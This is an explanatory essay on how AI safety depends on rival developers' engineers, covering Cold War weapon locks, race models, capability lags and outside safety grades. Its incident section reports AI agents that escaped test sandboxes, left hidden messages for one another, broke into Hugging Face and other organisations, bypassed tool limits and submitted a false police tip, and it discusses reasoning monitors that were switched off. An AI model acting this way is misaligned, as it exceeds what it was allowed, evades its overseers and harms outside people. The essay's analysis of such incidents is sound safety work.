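# How AI safety depends on the engineers of rival developers

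## What it means to depend on a rival's engineers

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each depended partly on the other's engineers for protection against nuclear accidents. Both kept nuclear missiles ready to fire, and each promised to answer an attack with one of its own. A missile launched by mistake from either country would have killed people in the other, and the retaliation would have killed people in the country that launched it. So a device that kept one side's weapons from going off without orders protected people on both sides, including people who had no say in its design and no way to check that it worked.

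Frontier developers, the companies and state bodies working at or near the limit of current AI ability, may now be in a similar position. They compete with one another, and some are based in opposing states. If one of them loses control of a model, or releases one that people can easily use to cause harm, the damage may reach far beyond its customers. Everyone else therefore depends on safety work that they did not do and mostly cannot inspect.

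### From weapon locks to AI

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the nuclear version of this problem hard to ignore. Afterward, American officials worried about how well Moscow controlled its own weapons, a separate concern from how it intended to use them. The threat of retaliation can deter a leader who is deciding whether to attack, but it doesn't protect against a local commander who acts without orders, a thief, or a faulty circuit. Those are engineering problems, and the engineers who could fix them worked for the Soviet Union.

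One remedy was the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that stops anyone, including the weapon's own crew, from arming a nuclear weapon without the authorised code. An American living near a likely target was safer if Soviet warheads had such locks, whereas almost any other improvement to a Soviet weapon, such as longer range or better aim, left that American worse off. The United States eventually acted on this logic and shared information about its locks with the Soviet Union.

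Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI when he called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, quotes that phrase together with a 2021 recommendation from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress set up and that included Matheny. Matheny's other proposals from that time were more conventional. In CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*, an interview from his years on the Commission, he talked about war games and a working group with allies. Helping allies is easy to justify, but a lock for AI is a stranger proposal if, like the nuclear lock, it is meant to be useful when an opponent uses it.

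The Commission's recommendation concerned autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person directing each step. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, urged the government to "double down" on features that stop unauthorised people from operating or reprogramming these weapons. The Commission added that the government could, if appropriate, share these methods with Russia and China. It was unsure whether AI had a true equivalent of the PAL, meaning a technology that lowers the risk of accidental or unauthorised escalation without also making the weapon much better at fighting.

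That doubt is larger for general-purpose models than for weapons. A warhead does one thing that matters, and a lock can prevent it. A general-purpose model does thousands of things, and its dangerous uses require the same skills as its useful ones. For example, the ability to find software flaws helps both people who want to repair the software and people who want to break into it. Nobody has found a single point in a model where a lock would block the dangerous uses, and there may not be one.

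RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research institute, applies the Cold War argument to AI, saying that the United States may again want to "keep its competitors safer to assure its own safety". It also warns that many techniques for making AI safer can make it more capable, and concludes that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead. These are procedures, which protect people in a different way from the device at issue in the Cold War.

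### Device, rule and culture

People who call for a rival to be "safer" may have any of three things in mind, and they often slide between them.

A safety device is equipment or software that prevents a harmful event or limits the damage. A written safety rule is an instruction about what people must or must not do. Safety culture is the habits, incentives and authority that determine whether people follow the rules under pressure.

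A commercial bakery might protect its staff from a large dough mixer with a device and a rule. The device is a guard that cuts the power when someone lifts it. The rule, which every employee has signed, is never to reach into the bowl before unplugging the machine. In the week before a holiday, when orders are late, someone tapes down the switch under the guard so that the staff can scrape the bowl while it turns. The shift manager notices but keeps quiet, because the manager's bonus depends on output. The last trainee who complained now works Sundays. The device and the rule are both good, but somebody will eventually lose a finger, and an inspector who came on a slow day, when the tape was off, would find nothing wrong.

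AI companies have the same split. Many developers use a device called a classifier, a second program that screens users' requests to a model and blocks dangerous ones. An example of a rule is that no model goes on sale until it has passed a fixed set of tests. The culture shows in how a company responds when the tests are half finished, a competitor has just launched, and a junior engineer asks for two more weeks. Whether the engineer gets them depends on who has the authority to delay a launch and on what happened to the last person who tried.

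These things also travel differently. An engineer can describe a device to a rival or hand it over, though the description may carry other secrets with it. Anyone can copy a rule in an afternoon. RAND's preference for procedures makes sense if the main fear is that help will leak technical knowledge, but the bakery had a procedure too. Culture is the hardest to pass on, since it consists largely of who gets promoted and who gets ignored. A PAL was attractive partly because it asked so little of culture at the moment of danger: the lock held whether the crew was careful or not. (Someone still had to look after the codes.)

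A safeguard can also stop working when someone else runs the model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can put a classifier in front of every request. But if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, whoever downloads it can leave the classifier out.

Nationality is a poor guide to safety culture, and a developer depends on its rival's engineers even when the rival is the more careful party. In 2021 the Commission came close to assuming that the rival's culture is the bad one. It judged that existing Pentagon procedures were capable of ensuring safe and reliable AI weapons, and that there was "little evidence" that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures. But opposing militaries keep such procedures secret, so an outsider would probably see little evidence whether or not they were rigorous. Procedures are also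 only rules, which engineers may not follow. Ding's own research began from evidence against the assumption. He told Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy behind his fellowship, that China "has achieved a remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power, and often leads the world on the relevant measures. That record doesn't show that Chinese AI companies are careful, because aviation and nuclear power are old industries with long accident records and much foreign scrutiny, and frontier AI has little of either.

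### Rivals at home and rivals abroad

"Rival" covers two relationships, which differ in whether anyone has authority over both competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that compete for the same customers under the same government. Anthropic also competes with Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that trades abroad as Z.ai, and those two companies answer to opposing states.

At home, a court can order a company to hand over internal messages, question its engineers under oath and make it pay for harm. Courts mostly act after the damage, so they prevent harm mainly by giving companies a reason to be careful. That reason weakens if the worst accident would cost more than the company is worth. A regulator can act earlier if the law gives it the power to demand test results, send inspectors or block a product.

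A government can have leverage over a developer even without a settled licensing system. In *Locked Down*, an essay on AI policy, Leicht describes the "agonising rounds of negotiation" before the American administration accepted the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had to explain and demonstrate how its classifiers made the model refuse dangerous requests, and what their limits were. Leicht adds that the same safety case could never work for an open model. This is one commentator's account.

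Engineers who change employers take tacit knowledge with them, the know-how that people pick up by working together and can't fully write down. They also bring expectations about what a proper test looks like and when to object. California, home to several of the leading American developers, makes such moves easier than most places do, because its courts refuse to enforce most agreements that bar an employee from joining a competitor. A company can therefore learn a good deal about a domestic rival's habits by hiring from it, though it can also pick up bad habits this way.

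Almost none of this works between opposing states. An American court has no practical way to put an engineer in Beijing under oath, and a Chinese regulator cannot open the files of a laboratory in San Francisco. Security services are likely to take an interest in an engineer who moves from one country's leading developer to the other's. The remaining options are bargaining, trade restrictions, espionage and persuasion. Promises are also hard to check. In 2021 the Commission called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

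The Commission nevertheless saw some value in promises that nobody can verify. It wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to say the same. It reasoned that states have less reason to build risky command systems if they trust one another not to build them. On this view a country depends on its rival's engineers in a second way, because it can be hurt by its own reaction to mistakes it imagines them making, as well as by the mistakes they actually make.

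Political tension can also close existing channels, even when two states have a very clear shared interest, as they do in nuclear security. China and the United States opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing about ten years ago. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject, although experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

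Chinese developers are still supervised. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations at that time required some form of incident reporting, and suggested that Americans could learn from the experience. But those reports go to the Chinese government, which doesn't have to tell Americans what they contain. Someone in Shanghai who worries about an American laboratory has the same problem.

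### Where the developers stood in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the leading publicly available model was American. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that an earlier version of Claude had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Such a lag grows daily until the next release, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

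Other estimates of how far open-weight models trail the closed frontier differ somewhat. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag in general ability at four months in early 2026. The lag in hacking was longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch in October, reported that the top open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups tested different models in different ways, so the later, larger figure is weak evidence that the gap has widened again.

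These figures all describe models that outsiders can test. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, so their best work may trail by less than their open-weight models do. They are probably not hiding a lead, because most of the computing power is elsewhere. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

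Based on these numbers, Americans and Chinese people depend on each other's engineers, but with a delay. For now, an accident that only the most capable models could cause would most likely begin in an American laboratory, and people in China would have to rely on American engineers to prevent it. Some months later, a model that anyone can download has a similar ability, and Americans have to rely on Chinese engineers.

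In the spring of 2026, for example, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skill, to trusted defenders so that they could repair software first. About five months later, in the autumn, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu had released a model with similar skills and no meaningful safeguards against misuse. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, so their judgment of the safeguards deserves some caution. The evidence for the model's skills is stronger. Bogaart and her co-authors describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

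What a developer or government should do depends on three questions. The first is how far the harm from a rival's carelessness extends, since a careless developer might endanger mainly its own customers or might set the level of risk for everyone. The second is whether safety practices can be passed to a rival at all, since sharing a device may reveal secrets and a safety culture is hard to transfer. The third is whether contact between rivals, such as private talks, accident warnings or mutual inspection, changes what engineers do in their daily work.

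## How one developer's accident becomes everyone's risk

A failure at one developer can endanger outsiders in several ways. Its system may malfunction and do damage directly. Someone may steal a dangerous model, or the developer may release one without working safeguards. A company or state affected by an accident may mistake it for an attack. And a careless developer that pulls ahead pressures careful ones to cut corners, which makes accidents elsewhere more likely.

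In 2026 two leading American developers published accounts of their models doing unintended things on other people's computers. The damage was fairly small. The accounts are useful mainly because they describe how long the companies took to notice.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a long task by operating a computer.) Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in. The company was testing how well several models could hack, and the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

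According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its customers' models have because it wanted to measure the models' full skill. It relied on keeping the agents off the internet, but they got out. Although each agent was supposed to work alone, they also found ways to leave messages for one another and began dividing up the work. Part of the trouble was that the agents rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages.

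In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen some forbidden internet access and an agent leaving messages. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team began an incident response and closed some of the gaps. Its leaders didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems. Over several days, they ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day the company worked out that its own agents had broken in.

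By then Hugging Face had caught the intruder. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion and how its staff used more AI to reconstruct over 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents were behind the intrusion. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the activity before the two companies' teams were in contact. A later update added that the agents had used accounts on four other services.

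OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented the breach. One was a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which the company ran on most of its internal coding work but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the company has improved its monitoring with hindsight since then, so the version it had in July may have done worse. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software surrounding its customer product could make a model over 100 times less prone to compromise infrastructure in the same test. Hugging Face's safety had depended on whether somebody at another company turned on these safeguards for an internal test, and on whether a warning from May reached the people who could stop the work in July.

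### What Anthropic found in its own records

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its model Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

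On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted the site's tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case. This took no hacking skill. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and only that label had kept it from a homicide detective. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip.

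Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than four earlier ones, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to tests that the same outside partner had built. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done. That search missed some transcripts, and the fourth case, from January, surfaced only in August, while staff were gathering records to share with METR, an independent research group that tests AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. CyberScoop, a news site on computer security,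 reported that two of the first three organisations affected hadn't detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them.

Outside testers can have the same kind of accident. In nine of 43 runs of a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice, but it has since stopped doing so. Anthropic has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

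These are companies' accounts of their own mistakes. They can't show which developers are more careful, because a developer that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches.

### Stolen models, false alarms and pressure

A developer can switch off a misbehaving model on its own computers, but not a copy that someone else has. In 2017 the WannaCry attack, which the American and British governments blame on North Korea, disrupted British hospitals using a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had built and lost control of. A stolen AI model would work in much the same way, since anyone with the file could use it to attack others. OpenAI's research model got into Hugging Face without anyone trying to make it do so. OpenAI has since encrypted the model and restricted access to it, but a thief with a copy could have chosen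 the targets. Releasing an open-weight model, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3, similarly puts copies beyond the developer's control.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites the influenza epidemic of 1977–78, an older example from biology of an escape that nobody could reverse. Genetic sequencing suggests that the virus came from a research laboratory, and it spread through many countries that had nothing to do with the research.

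An accident can also do harm through the response to it. For about four days in July 2026, Hugging Face knew that something had attacked it but not that the cause was a test gone wrong at another American company. The two firms were on good terms and sorted it out quickly. If the agents had instead broken into a Chinese ministry during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to an American company, which would have sincerely denied responsibility until 20 July. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers could check the radars and satellites, which showed nothing. No equivalent check exists for an accidental break-in by AI agents, because the break-in really happened, even though nobody intended it. A hotline for warning a rival about such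 accidents can't help until the developer knows it has had one.

Pressure on careful developers is harder to document, since a company rarely announces that it has skipped a test to keep up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some laboratory evidence. Participants in a simulated race repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, in three versions of the game with different maximum risks. Their unsafe choices were more closely related to their position in the race than to the size of the risk or their own attitude to risk. The risk fell on the player who took it, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when the risk falls on strangers, though there is little reason to expect them to be more careful then.

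### Adding up the risk

Suppose that each developer has some chance p of causing an accident within a year that harms everyone, and that the accidents are independent, so that one makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through the year safely is the chance that every developer avoids an accident, which means multiplying together all the values of (1 − p). The chance of at least one accident is the rest:

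P = 1 − ∏(1 − p)

Suppose four careful developers each have a 1% risk of an accident and a careless one has a 10% risk. (These numbers are invented, as nobody has a reliable estimate for any real developer.) The chance that all five avoid an accident is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 86.5%, so the risk of at least one accident is about 13.5%. Halving the careless developer's risk lowers this to about 8.7%. Eliminating the risk at the other four, which is surely harder, lowers it only to 10%.

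A careful developer's own safety work still matters. Cutting one percentage point of risk at a careful developer lowers the total by 0.87 points, nearly as much as the 0.96 points from the same cut at the careless developer. The careless developer matters more because it has ten points to remove instead of one, and because the first few are probably easy to remove. Switching on a monitor that the company already owns takes much less work than inventing a better one.

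The total risk also grows with the number of developers, even if all of them are careful. Five developers at 1% each produce a total risk of 4.9%, and twenty produce 18.2%. To keep the total near 5% with twenty developers, each would have to cut its own risk to about 0.26%, roughly a quarter of the original 1%. Risk also accumulates over time. If the 13.5% in the first example is an annual figure and nothing changes, the chance of at least one accident in five years is about 52%.

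The weakest assumption here is that accidents are independent. The four intrusions by Claude had a single cause, the partner's misconfigured tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute all ran hacking tests with safeguards turned off, and all three had accidents within a few months. Both companies also say their models tend to work around an obstacle when they should stop. Developers use similar training methods, hire from the same pool of engineers and buy from the same suppliers, so they are likely to share some failures.

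Overlap of this kind lowers the chance that anyone has an accident, if each developer's own risk stays the same. In the extreme case, the careful developers fail only when the careless one does, and the total risk is exactly 10%. Halving the careless developer's risk then halves the total, and making the other four perfectly safe doesn't change it. But overlap also makes simultaneous failure much more likely, which would leave no developer in good shape to help the others clean up. With independent risks, the chance that all five fail in the same year is one in a billion. If the careful four always fail together, and only when the careless one does, that chance is 1%.

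Accidents can also cause more accidents. If one developer releases a model that is good at breaking into computers, thieves have a better chance of stealing everyone else's models, and every p in the formula rises.

### Weakest link or best shot

Economists call safety of this kind a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they helped to provide it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a public good don't always add up. Everyone may instead get the level of the smallest contribution, under a weakest-link rule, or the largest, under a best-shot rule. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the difference with city walls. If a city has one wall of varying height, its safety depends on the wall's lowest point. If it has several walls, only the highest one matters.

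Hirshleifer's theory predicts that people under-provide the good less when the weakest link decides the outcome than when the best shot does, which may seem backwards. Someone responsible for one link of a chain knows that nobody else can make up for a bad link, whereas someone who expects a neighbour to build the highest wall has little reason to build one. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this on real people in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the pattern that the theory predicts.

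Under a weakest-link rule, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful participant, so everyone settles at the level chosen by whoever benefits least from safety relative to its cost. Varian shows that adding participants with different costs makes such a system less reliable, because a larger group is likely to include someone with less reason to be careful. His remedy is a legal standard of due care, with liability for anyone who falls below it. A US court could hold Anthropic and OpenAI to that standard, but not Zhipu, which is based in China.

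The weakest-link rule does not exactly describe AI. When risks are small and independent, they nearly add up. The five risks in the example sum to 14%, and the true total is 13.5%, so a careful developer's extra effort still lowers the total even when a rival is careless. The formula approaches a weakest-link rule only if one developer's risk is very high or failures overlap. With the careless developer at 90%, the total is 90.4%, and the other four hardly matter. With complete overlap, the total equals the largest single risk, which is Hirshleifer's rule. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) analyses the cases in between as "weaker-link" goods, of which Hirshleifer's weakest-link case is the extreme, and most AI accidents probably belong in this category.

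The answer also depends on the route. Keeping a dangerous ability out of public hands is close to a weakest-link problem, because it takes restraint from every developer that has the ability, and a single release of weights undoes it. Repairing software is closer to a best-shot problem, because if one very capable team finds and fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the fix is protected, however careless other developers are. Anthropic was relying on this when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first.

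A strong defender might contain another developer's failure after it has begun. Hugging Face did roughly that in July without OpenAI's help, using open models to analyse the break-in. If containment usually works, the leading developer is the one to worry about, because nobody else's defences can match its systems.

Suppose that the careless developer has a 10% risk of an accident and the leader has a 1% risk of one that nobody can contain. If defenders stop half of the careless developer's failures, a 5% risk remains. The leader's risk becomes the larger one only if they stop more than nine in ten. Two of the first three organisations that Claude broke into noticed nothing, so defenders seem far from that level. However, this comparison treats all accidents as equally bad. If the most capable systems could cause much worse accidents than the rest, the leader's risk would be a concern well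 before containment reached 90%.

### Why racing teams cut corners

A developer chooses how careful to be, and that choice depends on its rivals, so its risk is not the fixed number assumed so far. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of this choice.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the winner's AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

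A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, μ, sets how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety. If μ is small, the teams are so close in ability that skimping on safety determines who wins.

Each team then settles on the safety level that is best for it given what the others do, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that each of n teams has safety level s, and one considers lowering its own slightly. Its chance of winning rises by 1/μ per unit of safety it gives up. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the gain per unit is se/μ. The chance of disaster also rises, but this matters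 only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected loss per unit is 1/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), or at total safety if that figure is above 1.

The equation explains why more teams are dangerous. With five teams instead of two, a team wins less often, so it has less reason to fear its own carelessness, while the benefit of skimping is as large as before. The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

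| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Every team's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when the teams know one another's capabilities, a result that surprised the authors. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether skimping on safety would make any difference. A leading team that knows exactly how close the runner-up is lowers its own safety until the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it. This makes close races very dangerous. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

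Reducing enmity between teams never increases the risk. Halving it to 0.5 cuts the risk for two fully informed teams from 41.7% to 22.9%. The other results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and talent matters a lot, extra teams can make the race slightly safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. For example, when the importance of talent (μ) is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. When enmity and the importance of talent are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

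The percentages mean little in themselves, but two of the assumptions behind them can be compared with the events of 2026. The first is that safety work slows development. This is supported at least in part by OpenAI's statement that its response to the July incident came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". The second is that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. The July incident is evidence against this, since the accident came from an unfinished research model when nobody had won.

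### Luck, gaps and what rivals know

Armstrong and his co-authors also assumed that the team with the highest score always wins, but in real research a weaker team can get lucky. When Emery-Xu and colleagues changed this assumption, the result about information largely reversed.

In their model, two states race, and each state's performance is again its capability minus its safety. The state with the higher performance is now more likely to win, but it can still lose. How much a lead improves its odds depends on a number m, the decisiveness of the race. A state that leads by half a unit wins about 62% of the time when m = 1 and about 99% of the time when m = 10. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

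Revealing both sides' capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less and can take more precautions, while states that discover they are nearly level drop their precautions to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In most races, then, it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

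The atomic bomb is a historical example. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Edward Teller privately urged delay to allow more calculations. The American government pressed on, partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Germany was well behind, and Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

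They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's safety counts. The more the loser's safety matters relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, because safety is then a public good and each state leaves some of the work to the other. This more pessimistic version is closer to what happened in 2026.

Whether openness about capabilities is good for AI safety therefore depends on how decisive a lead in the AI race is. At the end of 2026 leads didn't look very decisive, since several of a few months had come and gone without giving anyone a lasting victory. But some developers and governments expect the first to build superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, to win everything, and they act on that expectation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that expect this. In the model, certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages them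 to race, while moderate uncertainty makes a mutual pause rational under more conditions, because neither side can be sure there is anything to win. A smaller prize for the winner also makes a pause more stable.

The size of the gap between rivals matters as well, and here the level of hostility decides which way the effect runs. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model states that can either deploy a technology now or wait until they understand its risks better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is weak, it holds back from risky technology unless it catches up, so a close race is the dangerous kind. If the rivals are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, it can't win by waiting, and it gambles. The risk then falls if it catches up. (In some conditions, making the technology safer also leads states to take more risk with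 it.)

This complicates policy towards China. American export controls on advanced chips aim to keep Chinese developers behind. On this model, that makes everyone safer if relations are tolerable or the controls leave China far behind. If relations are bad and China stays within a few months, the same controls could produce the model's dangerous case, a runner-up that is both desperate and capable. *The IAEA Solution* uses a related model to describe an alternative, a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of work in return, but this succeeds only for certain sizes of gap.

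A race to the bottom isn't inevitable in any of these models, and the developers' behaviour in 2026 didn't look like a pure one. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face incident, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also briefly stopped some of its training and hacking tests and called for slower development across the industry. These pauses were partial and temporary, and each came after the company's own accidents, but both companies lost time that a competitor could have used.

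*Racing to Ruin* (2026) suggests why such pauses are hard to extend. In this model, firms at the frontier share one risk of disaster, and when that risk is high enough relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If they can't observe one another well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm keeps going, hoping the others will quit first. A firm in that position might be willing to stop, but it has to know whether its rivals have stopped.

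## What outsiders can learn about safety inside a rival lab

A company or government that wants to know how careful a rival is can read what the rival publishes, test the models it releases, and listen to auditors and former employees. In 2025 and 2026, all of these produced evidence, a good deal of it about rivals' models and much less about how their engineers work.

### Company reports and outside grades

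The leading American developers publish a safety report, often called a system card, with most major models. It describes the safety tests, their results, and the safeguards the company added. The company chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to include, so a careless developer and a careful one can publish very similar reports.

The choice of tests can change how capable a model appears. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. The model was about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but on the benchmarks CAISI had committed to in advance, it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. A company can get a flattering result without lying by picking favourable tests, and it can do the same when it reports on safety.

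The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Its staff collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. They sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best, and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. A company's grade in a domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain grades.

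The table shows the overall results from July 2026 and the grades in two of the domains. Risk assessment covers how a company tests for dangerous abilities. Current harms covers how its released models perform on outside safety benchmarks, as well as incidents, privacy and military use. An A counts as 4.0 and an F as 0.

| Developer | Country | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms |
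|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | D- | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The order matched national stereotypes better seven months earlier. The Independent reported that Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades in the December 2025 edition, with Alibaba Cloud just behind DeepSeek. Since then xAI has fallen below two Chinese companies, and Mistral has entered the index in last place.

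Some of the panel's findings are about practice inside the companies. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model was complete only after its own staff had used it widely for a period. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, the panel couldn't tell which internal body, if any, could halt a launch against the executives' wishes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

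But the institute can't verify what companies tell it, and it concedes that its method "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". The bakery with the taped-down switch would have scored well, since it had a guard on the mixer and a rule that everyone had signed. Two of the 37 indicators also partly measure a company's attitude to the institute. One is whether the company answered the survey, and the other is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised.

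### Tests of rivals' models

In a black-box test, the tester sends requests to a model and scores the answers without seeing the developer's records, so the test doesn't depend on what a rival chooses to disclose. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and the centre published at least five between September 2025 and July 2026.

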